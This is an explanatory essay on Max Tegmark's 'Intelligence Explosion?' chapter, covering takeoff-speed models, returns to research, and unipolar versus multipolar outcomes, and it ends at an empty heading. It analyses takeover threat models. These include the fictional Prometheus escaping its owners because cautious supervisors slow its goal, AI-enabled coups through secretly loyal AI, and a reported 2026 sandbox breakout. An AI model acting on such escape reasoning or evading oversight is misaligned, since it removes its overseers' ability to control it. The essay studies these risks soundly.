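# Max Tegmark on the intelligence explosion, takeoff speed and unipolar or multipolar outcomes

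## The argument of the chapter and the story it starts from

Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who made his name in cosmology and now also leads a research group on AI. In 2014 he and four others founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to humanity's future, including AI. In *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017), a book for general readers about where AI might lead, he sorts living things by how much of themselves they can redesign. Bacteria (Life 1.0) evolve both their bodies and their behavior. Humans (Life 2.0) evolve their bodies but learn most of what they know. Life 3.0, which does not yet exist on Earth, would design both its hardware and its software, and he thinks it might arrive through AI. The fourth chapter, "Intelligence Explosion?", is about how that could happen and who would be in charge afterwards.

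The chapter depends on a few definitions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans; Tegmark's stricter wording is "any cognitive task". Superintelligence is AI far beyond human level in general intelligence. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI designs a better AI, which then designs a better one, and an intelligence explosion is the rapid growth in machine intelligence that this process might drive. None of these definitions requires consciousness, malice or a robot body. Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals, and he worries about machines that are very good at accomplishing goals people do not share.

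### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion is half a century older than the book. Irving John Good was a British mathematician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design better machines than people can, those could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything again, so long as the machine was docile enough to explain how to control it. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the later idea of a "singularity" to this paper, and Tegmark uses that word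 as a synonym for intelligence explosion.

Most of the argument follows from the definition, since a machine that is better than people at every intellectual task is also better at designing machines. But the definition does not determine how quickly the machines improve. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, yet his premises would still hold if a machine took ten years to design its successor and the successor took twenty to design the next, and that would not be an explosion. Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, starts *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* from Good's paragraph and treats the rate of growth as an open problem.

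Good got the date wrong too, thinking it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. He also thought its designers would first have to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. Tegmark rejects the strong form of that idea. In the podcast interview *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022), he called it a fallacy that people must work out how their own intelligence operates before they can build something smarter.

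### Three steps to a takeover

Tegmark breaks the path from present-day AI to a takeover of the world into three steps:

1. Build human-level AGI.
2. Use the AGI to create superintelligence.
3. Use the superintelligence to take over the world, or unleash it to do so.

He does not try to show that any of these will happen. He argues that each is hard to dismiss.

Tegmark's main reason for thinking AGI can be built comes from physics. A brain is a collection of quarks and electrons arranged so that it works as a powerful computer, and no known law of physics rules out a better arrangement. Hardware doesn't look like an obvious barrier either. Published estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a brain tend to fall around 10¹⁷ FLOPS (floating-point operations per second), about the speed of the fastest supercomputer of 2016, which cost about $300 million. The roboticist Hans Moravec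 got a far lower figure by starting from the retina. A conventional computer needs about 10⁹ FLOPS to match the retina's image processing, and he estimated that the whole brain does ten thousand times as much computation. That gives 10¹³ FLOPS, roughly the speed of a $1,000 computer in 2015.

These two numbers differ by a factor of ten thousand, and they are estimates of different things. Tegmark says nobody knows how much computing human-level intelligence takes, but he concludes from the estimates that a shortage of hardware is no longer a strong argument against AGI. He admits that nobody knows how far researchers are from the right algorithms either, and that they may never find them. He answers people who are sure they won't with the example of Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

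Tegmark uses Good's argument to get from AGI to superintelligence, but he starts with a machine that merely equals humans, whereas Good started with one far above every human. Tegmark reasons that AI research is a cognitive task, so an AGI can do it. He argues that it could then go on designing better AGI until it reached the limits set by the laws of physics, which seem to allow intelligence far above the human level. Tegmark therefore needs an assumption that Good didn't. A machine no better than its makers adds nothing by quality alone, so it has to be faster, cheaper or more numerous, and in the story Tegmark tells to illustrate the point, it is faster.

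The argument that AI could take over rests on an analogy. Humans came to dominate other animals by outsmarting them, so something smarter could plausibly dominate humans. Tegmark still makes this argument. In an October 2026 interview reported by InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей із ролі головних* (2026), he said that people should think of superintelligent AI as a new species and not just as a tool. He defined a species as an entity that can retain its complexity and copy itself, which is almost the definition of life in his book. Superhuman robots could clear land, build factories and make more robots. He added that people keep horses because they are useful or pleasant to have around, and destroy ants that get in the way. The analogy gives a reason to worry about losing control, but it is based on a single case and doesn't explain how a program in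 a data center would gain control in practice.

Tegmark concedes as much about all three arguments, which he calls "frustratingly vague and unspecific". That is why he turns to a story.

### The Omega Team

The book opens with the story, and the fourth chapter examines it. A group inside a technology company, the Omega Team, secretly builds an AI called Prometheus. Its makers have read Good, so they have concentrated on one skill, programming AI systems, while Prometheus remains far below human level at much else. It runs on a large private computer cluster that has no internet connection but stores a copy of much of the web. Because it has spare hardware and stored data, it can improve a great deal through better software alone.

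The team starts Prometheus at nine on a Friday morning. At first it is slightly worse than its makers at programming AI, but so much faster that it does thousands of person-years of work in the time they take to finish an energy drink. By ten it has completed version 2.0, which is still below human level. Version 5.0, at two in the afternoon, far exceeds the team's performance targets. By nightfall they have version 10.0 and put it to work earning money.

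The team starts by making money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay. Prometheus can handle about half of the task categories, and the team earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends renting computers. Customers pay after about eight hours, so the money doubles every eight hours. That is roughly 9% an hour, or a factor of eight each day. But the team soon finds that it cannot earn more than about a million dollars a day there without attracting attention.

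The Omegas choose animated films and series as their next product. Computer games look like the best option, but a game has to run on the customer's own machine, where the Omegas could not be sure of containing code that Prometheus wrote. Prometheus makes its first film by Sunday night, and the website opens the following Friday. Revenue reaches $10 million a day within a month and passes $100 million a day after three months.

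The story moves much more slowly from here. The Omegas hire scientists and engineers and give them research reports by Prometheus, disguised as the work of colleagues at other sites. Within two years these employees are producing better computer hardware than the world has ever had, which the Omegas use only to upgrade Prometheus. Companies that the Omegas secretly own bring out new batteries, solar panels, drugs and robots. The Omegas also set up free news channels within the first year and spend another year winning the public's trust before using the channels to persuade. Parties that favor tax cuts, smaller armies, free trade and open borders start winning elections, and national governments shrink. An alliance of the Omegas' companies takes over schools, health care and roads, and effectively becomes a world government. It can buy people's loyalty with a modest share of the profits,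 because the poorest half of humanity earned only about 4% of the world's income before Prometheus.

In the story, takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI, takes days, but the takeover of the world takes years. Part of the delay comes from the owners, who refuse to release anything they cannot contain and won't let Prometheus run factories. The rest comes from waiting for engineers to learn what the reports tell them, viewers to trust a news channel, and voters to vote. An outsider would see a technology boom lasting several years and could not tell that the decisive part had happened over one weekend in a locked room. Slow change in the economy is therefore poor evidence of a slow takeoff, at least if the owners keep quiet. The weekend still matters to the outcome because it gives the Omegas a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control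 of the world.

The story also departs from the three steps it is supposed to illustrate, because Prometheus never goes through a stage of matching humans at everything. It surpasses them at AI programming on the first day, while it is still bad at making films and can do only half of the task categories on Mechanical Turk. Self-improvement starts before AGI and later produces general ability. If an explosion happened this way, a society that waited for AGI before worrying about it would be too late.

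### Tyrants and runaways

Tegmark then imagines a different ending, in which the head of the Omega Team either secretly shares the aims of Hitler or Stalin or starts with good intentions until absolute power corrupts him. Governments already try to record all electronic communications. Prometheus could understand these records and combine them with phone locations, card payments and camera footage to follow what nearly everyone on Earth was doing and thinking. This surveillance could easily lead to a police state in which everyone must wear a device that reports on them and can punish them instantly. An automated force would carry out orders to kill that human police might refuse, and Tegmark thinks people would find such a state virtually impossible to overthrow.

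The leaders' good intentions might not help, since a government or a rival could raid the building and take the technology. Tegmark put the same worry more simply in his 2022 interview with Wiblin and Harris, when he asked listeners to picture their least favorite political leader in charge of whichever organization has the best AI.

In the other variation, Prometheus escapes from its owners' control. It could do so without being resentful or cruel. If its goal is to help humanity flourish as fast as possible, cautious and much less capable supervisors slow it down, and it can reach the goal sooner by taking charge. The takeover follows the Omegas' plan but goes faster because their restrictions no longer apply. Prometheus earns its first million dollars within a day. It also builds the robots, and it sells the games that its owners were afraid to sell, making $250 million in the first week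 and $10 billion before long.

### How to read the stories, and what stays open

Tegmark asks readers to take these scenarios "with a grain of salt". He deliberately chose them from the fastest and most dramatic end of the range, and he does not call them the most likely futures. He argues that people need to understand such outcomes well enough to take precautions in time, unless they can convince themselves that the outcomes are extremely unlikely. He compares spending on AI safety to buying home insurance, which makes sense for anyone who thinks a fire is possible.

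That is a fair defense of the exercise, but it puts the burden of proof on the doubters, and for almost any technology that does not exist yet, it is hard to show that something is extremely unlikely. The detail in the story can also mislead. The claim that deserves attention is the general one, that a fast takeoff could put one group in control. The full story is much less probable because each added element, from the films to the elections, could go differently.

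He leaves three questions open. Will anyone ever build AGI? If so, will takeoff be fast or slow, or will there be none? And who or what will control an intelligence explosion and its aftermath, and with what goals? The answer to the last question depends on how well people can control an AI and on how much an AI can control. He writes that for every scenario in the chapter, he knows at least one well-respected AI researcher who considers it a real possibility.

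Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, describes a debate with Tegmark that touched on a real incident from the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI system broke out of its sandbox, a closed test environment. They disagreed about whether it was a case of rogue AI or of human error. They agreed that AI systems should get only the access they need, and that companies will not regulate themselves adequately.

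At the end of the chapter, Tegmark calls "what will happen" a trick question. He argues that humans will have built the AI, so they should ask what they want to happen, and he wrote the chapter largely to get them to ask this.

Tegmark relied on other people's guesses about when AGI would arrive. The institute he co-founded polled the AI researchers at its conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, and the median answer was 2055, though some guessed hundreds of years or more. At a follow-up conference two years later, the median was 2047. The respondents had accepted an invitation to discuss the future of AI, so they may not have been typical of the field, but the eight-year drop suggests that opinion was moving quickly. In 2022 Tegmark told Wiblin and Harris that AI had come along faster than he had hoped and left less time for work on safety, which he called the "worst-case scenario".

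As of December 2026, AGI in Tegmark's strict sense has not arrived. AI systems are well above most people at some cognitive tasks but still below them at others. Forecast dates have moved much closer, though. In *'I was seriously wrong'*, Croxton (2026) reported in November that experts think superintelligent AI, a higher bar than AGI, may come as soon as 2027, and that AI is already speeding up research in a way that could turn into a runaway loop. This is not directly comparable with the second conference's forecast of 2047, which was a median rather than an earliest possible date.

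## How fast machine intelligence would grow

When AGI arrives and how fast it improves afterwards are separate questions. A person could expect AGI in fifty years and superintelligence a week later, or AGI next year and superintelligence in the next century.

### What counts as fast

Tegmark describes a fast takeoff as one that goes from subhuman to vastly superhuman intelligence in "days, not decades". In his summary of the chapter, a slow takeoff takes "years or decades", and he has no name for one that lasts weeks or months. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of Tegmark's vocabulary, adds a moderate category. According to *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace's 2014 notes for an online reading group on the book, Bostrom's fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

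Bostrom measures takeoff from the point when a machine reaches human level, while Tegmark measures it from somewhat earlier. Bostrom also cares about how much people could do during takeoff. If it took decades, governments could negotiate treaties and build new institutions. If it took months, they would have to rely on existing institutions, and if it took hours, on plans they had already made.

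Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, measures takeoff by its effect on the economy. The research group AI Impacts quotes his test, which counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with the usual rate of around 3%, so even a "slow" takeoff would be the fastest growth in history. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that slow takeoff is more likely. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first, and that alone would transform the economy.

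These definitions can classify the same events differently. In 2023 Tom Davidson, who models AI progress, forecast that about three years would pass between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that he expected significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. Bostrom's definition counts only that last year, which makes the takeoff moderate. Counting from 20% of jobs gives about four years, which Tegmark would call slow. Christiano's test would also not detect a secret takeoff like the Omegas' until long afterwards.

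### Effort divided by difficulty

Tegmark takes his account of speed from an equation of Bostrom's:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into making the AI smarter. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given improvement takes. Nobody has units for either, so the equation mostly helps to separate how much effort goes in from how much each bit of effort achieves.

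Tegmark is confident that once a machine does most of the work of improving itself, the effort going into improvement will grow with its intelligence, because a smarter machine does more and better work. He is much less sure about recalcitrance, the difficulty of making further improvements, which he thinks could rise or fall as AI passes the human level. If recalcitrance stays fairly constant, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its current level. It then grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals, like a population or a nuclear chain reaction.

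A lot depends on that condition. Suppose the machine supplies all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence *I*, and the first doubling of *I* takes a month. Ten doublings multiply *I* by 1,024.

| Recalcitrance | Rate of improvement | Tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | proportional to *I* | 1 month | 10 months |
| Rises as √*I* | proportional to √*I* | about 23 months | about 75 months |
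| Falls as 1/*I* | proportional to *I*² | about an hour and a half | just under 2 months |

In the second row, each doubling takes √2 (about 1.41) times as long as the one before. In the third row, each takes half as long, so the total time in months is 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which approaches two without reaching it. Taken literally, this means intelligence would become infinite at the two-month mark. All three machines double once in the first month, but one needs more than six years to reach the level that another reaches within two months.

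Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity's future, examines such runaway curves in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, and he treats the infinity as a sign that something outside the equation must take over before then. He suggests generation time, the time one AI takes to produce a better one. If that time can never fall below, say, a day, then only a finite number of improvements fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount, though growth could still be faster than exponential for a while. He thinks progress could plausibly start as a human-speed exponential, accelerate as AI took over the research, settle into a much steeper exponential when generation time could not get any shorter, and finally level off.

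Ord also points out that whether progress looks linear or exponential can depend on how it is measured. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A claim that intelligence "doubles every month" therefore means little unless the measure is specified.

Bostrom went further than Tegmark and thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. He expected the effort put into improving AI to rise around the human level, and he saw several ways in which recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, could fall. Grace does not think the argument holds. Bostrom calls the point after which an AI contributes most of the work on its own improvement the crossover, and Grace points out that he assumes, without saying so, that either this point is close or progress is already explosive before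 it. In her example, Google makes its search engine 10% faster. If its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its time. The improvement feeds back into Google's own work, but far too weakly to cause explosive growth.

Tegmark says "we simply don't know yet", which is the easier position to defend. His claim of exponential growth depends on a condition, and he does not claim that the condition holds.

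### Software, hardware and the price of an hour's work

Even exponential growth can be slow if each doubling takes twenty years. Tegmark calls a takeoff fast when the doubling time is hours or days. He thinks the speed depends on whether the next improvement needs only new software, which an AI could write in seconds to hours, or new hardware, which could take months or years to make.

Bostrom calls spare computing power like the Omegas' a hardware overhang. Their stored copy of the web is a content overhang, because Prometheus cannot make good use of most of it at first but already has the material it needs to learn from as it gets smarter.

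A commenter on Grace's notes doubted that either overhang would still exist by the time it mattered. An AI that reads very fast would presumably have read most of the internet before it reached human level. And if computers are cheap and can partly make up for bad software, its makers would probably have bought plenty of them by then. Developments since 2017 support this doubt. In Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, an interview from July 2026, Tegmark explained the speed of recent progress by saying that companies can fill a building the size of an aircraft hangar with machines, supply a gigawatt of power and give the AI everything ever written to learn from. A company that has done this has already used much of the extra hardware and text that was still available to Prometheus. Better algorithms could still get more out of the same machines, so some hardware overhang may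 remain.

The distinction between quick software and slow hardware has also become less clear. Prometheus rewrites its program in less than a day, but developers have to train current models, and Ord counts improvements to pretraining, the long first stage of training, among the loops that take months. An AI can take just seconds to redesign its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions. But Ord expects the gains from that to run out soon if the model itself stays the same.

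Tegmark adds that an intelligence explosion also depends on cost. If the first human-level AGI cost $1 million for each hour of human-level work, it would not improve itself, because human programmers would do the job for far less. If these programmers then cut the cost to $100,000 an hour, to $1,000, and eventually to $1, the machine would at some point become much cheaper than they are. Its owners could then lay them off and spend the money on computing time for more research, which would cut the cost further and start the explosion.

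The threshold is useful because it separates being able to do a task from being worth using for it, which accounts of the singularity often confuse. It is still imprecise, because a company in a race might pay more than a human wage to get research sooner. AI also becomes cheaper than people at some tasks long before others, so the $1 machine may write code while people still decide what it should write.

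### Does it need a simple design?

Robin Hanson, an economist and longtime critic of fast-takeoff arguments, reviewed the book in 2017 under the title *Tegmark's Book of Foom*. "Foom" is slang for an AI that very quickly redesigns its own software. Hanson thinks the scenario assumes that a small team could find a simple, general design for intelligence, and that this design would let a computer become much smarter in the abstract before it was good at anything in particular. The computer could then pick up any skill with modest data and hardware. He objects that people do not learn this way, since students mostly acquire particular skills and struggle to apply a lecture to a slightly different exam question a month later. He adds that technology has usually advanced without huge leaps. Hanson looked in the book for a reason to expect AI to be different, and found little beyond Tegmark's suspicion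 that there are simpler ways to build a thinking machine than the one evolution found.

He gets one detail wrong when he writes that Prometheus manages without vast amounts of hardware, because Tegmark makes that hardware part of the explanation. The larger complaint is fair, since Tegmark never argues at any length that such a design exists.

An intelligence explosion needs AI that can do the work of AI researchers, and this could be possible even if there is no master algorithm to find. The work could consist of thousands of small, specialized improvements to chips, training methods and scaffolds. A machine that made these improvements faster and more cheaply than people would speed up progress.

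Developments since 2017 partly support both sides. Language models learned a wide range of skills from one general method, which counts against Hanson's view. But they needed enormous amounts of text and hardware, and Ord notes that much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practices on tasks whose answers a computer can check. He thinks performance may plateau on tasks without such checks. That is closer to Hanson's view than to Prometheus, which became good at everything else because it was good at programming AI. The reply to Hanson therefore works for an explosion over months or years but is much weaker for one over a weekend.

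### Returns to research

If AI progress comes from many small improvements, its speed depends on how quickly they get harder to find. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson took up this question for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Ord sets out the standard model, which recent work on the subject borrows from the economist Charles Jones:

rate of progress ∝ *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

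Here *L* is the amount of research labor and *A* is the efficiency of AI software, or how much AI labor a given set of chips can supply. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is above 0 because researchers find the easy ideas first. Once AI does the research, *L* is the number of chips multiplied by *A*. If the number of chips stays fixed, the rate of progress becomes proportional to *A*^(1+λ−β).

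Growth is exponential when λ equals β. If λ is larger, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. If β is larger, each doubling takes longer, though progress need not stop. In the table's square-root case, β exceeds λ by 0.5. The case that reaches infinity in two months lies just outside the model, since it would require researchers who never duplicate work and ideas that never get harder to find.

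Small differences in the combined exponent around 1 greatly change the speed of growth. If the first doubling takes one month, ten doublings take about 20 months with an exponent of 0.8 and just under 6 months with an exponent of 1.2. Ord warns that measurements of AI progress are rough and noisy, so it is very hard to tell the two cases apart in advance. He also points out that the model describes efficiency, not intelligence, and regards it as something like a lower bound because AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

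The model leaves out a possible shortage of chips for AI research experiments, which may matter more than either exponent. If the number of chips stays the same, a million additional AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, lists limited compute for experiments among the possible bottlenecks in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that none of these bottlenecks would be enough to stop an explosion, and thinks automated research could probably fit a decade of algorithmic progress into less than a year.

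A bottleneck limits progress less when other inputs can substitute for the scarce one. A comment on a 2026 post by Thomas Kwa, who works at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, gives an example in which researchers spend half their time on code and half on everything else, and progress needs both in fixed proportions. Even if AI made coding instant, the researchers could at most double their output. The same reasoning applies to experiments, but the limit is weaker if clever researchers can learn as much from smaller ones. More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Bottlenecks are a strong objection to a takeoff in days, but a considerably weaker one to a takeoff that lasts a few years.

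### The evidence of 2026

By 2026 AI was helping to build its successors, and outsiders had begun to ask how much it was speeding up the work. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had issued in February. METR criticized the report for overlooking the possibility of a substantial acceleration in AI research. It also thought Anthropic's survey of how its staff used the model provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how the questions were framed.

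Der Spiegel (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's developers used AI to write more than 80% of the code for their AI systems but had to check it line by line. A researcher named Yang told the magazine that this was not yet genuine recursive self-improvement, because humans still decided which part of the code the AI should improve.

AI's large share of the coding is a sign that the feedback loop has started. It does not show which row of the table the world is in, because AI would write most of the code both early in an explosion and if it only gave research a single large boost. Ord argues that no measurement over a limited period can settle this without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve. He adds that even a tenfold speed-up without an explosion would fit ten years of progress into each year and bring many of the same dangers.

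### Tegmark's red line

Tegmark no longer leaves open how fast machine intelligence would grow. In the July interview with Democracy Now! he called for a red line so "that nobody is allowed to do recursive self-improvement". He cited a paper he had co-written that put GPT-4 at 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5 at 57%. Once AI is better than anyone at the AI companies at making AI, he expects each version to create the next "at a crazy rapid pace". He compared this to gain-of-function research, in which biologists deliberately give a virus new abilities.

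He offered no new argument about recalcitrance, but the case for a ban may not depend on one. If early measurements cannot show whether growth will level off or run away, a government that waits for proof of an explosion may get it too late to act. He made the same insurance argument in his book, but for a much less expensive policy.

The line for a ban on recursive self-improvement is harder to draw because Tegmark and Ord use the term differently. Tegmark described "full" recursive self-improvement as pressing a button and coming back later to find that one version of ChatGPT has built its successor, unlike the step from ChatGPT-4 to ChatGPT-5, which many people had worked on. Ord uses the term for the whole range, including cases where humans still do almost all the work. A ban in Ord's sense would prohibit things that AI companies already do every day, while a ban on only the full version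 would still let AI write nearly all the code for its successor, as long as people directed the research.

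## One power or many

The speed of takeoff matters to Tegmark partly because it affects who ends up in charge. In a unipolar outcome, a single entity, such as a dictator, a company or a runaway AI, controls the Earth. In a multipolar outcome, many largely independent entities keep one another in balance.

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, had already defined a broader idea, the singleton, as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively controls the major features of its domain. According to the entry on the term at the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, a singleton could be a global democracy or dictatorship, as long as humanity behaves roughly like one coherent agent. Tegmark's "single entity" sounds more like one owner, although later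 in the chapter he too gives a world government as an example of a unipolar world.

A unipolar world is not always a tyranny, and a world of a dozen dictators with an AI each would be multipolar but not free. A multipolar world also may not last. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) uses "polytheism" both for a fairly stable balance among many AIs and for a long period in which they happen to be about equally powerful.

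### From a fast takeoff to one winner

Tegmark follows Bostrom in linking speed to the number of winners, but he says only that a fast takeoff "can facilitate" a unipolar outcome. Four things have to be true for one to lead to the other:

1. The leader's head start is longer than the takeoff.
2. Rivals cannot copy the technology in time.
3. Superior AI gives its owner control over people, weapons and territory.
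4. The leader uses that power to take over.

Someone who gave each of these four steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole argument about a 41% chance. A fast takeoff helps the leader stay ahead and leaves rivals less time to copy it, but it does not convert machine intelligence into military force or give the machine's owner a reason to use that force.

The Omegas have no close rivals, so their head start is easily longer than a takeoff of a few days. Real companies are much closer together. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. But Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the same gap in time becomes a much larger gap in capability once AI greatly accelerates AI research. Suppose a company is three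 months ahead. If capability doubles once a year, its AI is about 19% more capable than its rivals'. If capability doubles every month, its AI is eight times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 8,000 times. The leader may therefore not need to finish its takeoff before the others begin, since a big enough gap partway through could suffice.

So far, rivals have quickly caught up with the leading AI company. In *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)*, the technologist and science fiction author Ramez Naam counted 14 changes of the most capable model, among four companies, in the 12 months before he wrote. He adds that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are close behind, and he sees no obvious network effects or other feedback loops that would help one company pull away. This is good evidence about AI products up to now, but weaker evidence about an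 intelligence explosion, in which AI research would itself be the feedback loop and would need no customers. Public rankings also cannot include a model that a company keeps to itself, as the Omegas did.

Tegmark uses the Omegas' work on Mechanical Turk to show how competition would cut their profits. Suppose a job pays $2 and costs $1 to run. A rival with equally good software could offer to do it for $1.90, the Omegas could reply with $1.80, and the price would keep falling until it was barely above $1. At $2 a job, the Omegas' money doubles every eight hours, so $1,000 becomes $8,000 in a day, but at the lower price it would stay close to $1,000. Tegmark says the same would happen to the Omegas' other businesses, because all their quick profits came from a monopoly on the technology. The example shows that rivals would take away the leader's easiest source of money, but a company with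 rich investors or a government behind it could manage without it.

Superior AI could give its owner control in several ways. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn of AI workers loyal only to an institution's leader, of AI with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and of a few people with exclusive access to capabilities that would help them stage a coup. If the police and army already depended on AI that secretly obeyed one person, that person might never have to defeat them. Cotra describes a related danger in which only one company's AI is good enough to defend against its own AI, so the government has to rely on that company for protection. Or the company could keep its best AI for itself and develop weapons that threatened the US military.

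Finally, the leader has to want to take over. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not conquer the world. Its small stockpile may not have given it a decisive strategic advantage, so the case is weak evidence, but it does show that governments do not always use a lead fully. An AI that had escaped its owners might not have the same scruples or need anyone's permission.

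### A balance that may not last

If the argument fails and many powers come through the takeoff, the world could still become unipolar later. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives several reasons why this might happen. A second technological leap might give one power the decisive advantage that nobody got from the first. Groups of AI copies with the same goals could work together without the suspicion and shirking that limit human organizations, which might help large groups outgrow small ones. The powers could also unite by treaty to avoid wars and arms races, especially if advanced AI made it easier to check that everyone was complying.

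Unification by treaty would produce a singleton without conquest. The other two routes could end in conquest, and neither needs a fast takeoff at the start. Bostrom gives reasons why a balance of power could end, but they don't show that it is likely to end soon. If it lasted a few decades, people would have far more time to prepare than in the Omega story.

### Hierarchies and the speed of light

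Tegmark also approaches the question by looking at how living things organize themselves. Cells form bodies, people form companies and nations, and some nations give part of their power to organizations such as the European Union. He describes the result as multipolar but hierarchical, with cooperation and competition at every level.

He explains this with game theory, the mathematics of how parties choose when the results depend on one another's choices. He argues that cooperation lasts when it is a Nash equilibrium, which he defines as a situation where any party would be worse off if it changed its strategy. The standard definition requires only that no party can do better by changing its own strategy while all the others keep theirs. Under that definition, a party might lose nothing by changing, and several parties might gain by changing together. The second possibility matters for Tegmark's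 example of citizens who overthrow a government that does too little for them. A dictatorship can be a Nash equilibrium even if everyone hates it, because no citizen gains by rebelling alone.

An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone in it. Suppose two countries each decide whether to arm. If neither does, each gets 3 points, and if both do, each gets 1. A country that arms alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Whatever the other does, each country does better by arming, so both arm and get 1. Suppose they then set up an authority that takes 2 points from any country that arms. Arming alone now brings 2 points, less than the 3 a country gets if neither arms. Arming when the other country does brings −1, less than the 0 for staying unarmed, so neither country arms. Tegmark gives police forces and immune systems as real examples of authorities that punish cheaters, and he thinks parties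 can gain by giving up some power to a higher level for this reason.

Technology has extended these hierarchies over longer distances. Better transport makes coordination more valuable, and better communication makes it easier. Signals between cells made small multicellular organisms possible, nerves and blood vessels made large animals possible, and language helped people form villages and later empires. Tegmark expects superintelligence to continue the trend, perhaps across galaxies. Technology could increase or reduce freedom, because surveillance strengthens those at the top while cryptography and a free press help those lower down.

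Tegmark thinks a unipolar world would probably be stable even with present technology. He imagines a planet where everyone has the same language, culture, values and prosperity, and where nations are like states in a federation, with police but no armies. Today's competing nations are in a different equilibrium, and their citizens may be unwilling or unable to switch. If both arrangements are stable, which one follows the arrival of AGI depends on how the world gets there, including how fast the takeoff is.

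Even a single ruler could not decide everything centrally, because no signal travels faster than light. A message takes about 0.1 second to cross the Earth and come back. In Tegmark's example, a small AI that performs one operation every billionth of a second would complete 100 million operations while waiting for a planet-sized AI to give it permission. People think on a timescale of about 0.1 second. If each operation counts as one such moment of thought, the wait would feel like 10 million seconds, or about four months, much like sending a letter across the Atlantic in Columbus's time.

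The comparison overstates how fast the small AI thinks, since no useful thought takes just one operation. If each thought needed a million operations in sequence, the same delay would feel like ten seconds. Rulers have also controlled distant colonies by letter, giving governors general orders and punishing those who disobeyed. The speed of light therefore rules out micromanagement and makes it likely that even a unipolar world would have local decision-makers, but it does not prevent one power from ruling the planet. Control between galaxies would be much harder, because Earth would have to wait more than five million years for an AI in the Andromeda galaxy to answer a question.

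An AI that wants to rule has to keep control of its local decision-makers. Before it escapes, Prometheus must work out how to stop its many modules, running on different computers, from developing separate goals and turning against it. Tegmark calls this a "self-control problem", the counterpart of the Omegas' problem in controlling Prometheus. It gives a reason to doubt Bostrom's point about loyal copies, because copies that start with the same goals might not keep them after learning different things in different places. Tegmark does not know how large a system an AI could hold together, even with a decisive strategic advantage.

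In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, Robin Hanson objects that a slow historical trend toward coordination hardly implies that a single AI will quickly arise and take over. He adds that a team could stay ahead if it found a fast enough way to grow, but that this gives little indication of how likely anyone is to find one. He also sees no reason to think that several AIs would naturally become one, since related systems have not usually done so.

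The timescales support Hanson, since the trend from cells to nations took billions of years and is no guide to what happens in a week. But his objection doesn't apply well to this chapter, because Tegmark never claims there that the trend leads to one AI. He concludes only that a rapid explosion is likely to produce a single world power and that a slow one may be more likely to leave many, and he says it is unclear whether superintelligence will bring more central control or more individual freedom. Hanson's better evidence comes from later chapters, where Tegmark asks why a balance between superintelligences should last for millennia and suggests that rival owners of such AIs might be tempted to strike first, until only one AI was left. In those passages Tegmark leans toward a single winner without much argument.

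### The entente and the "suicide race"

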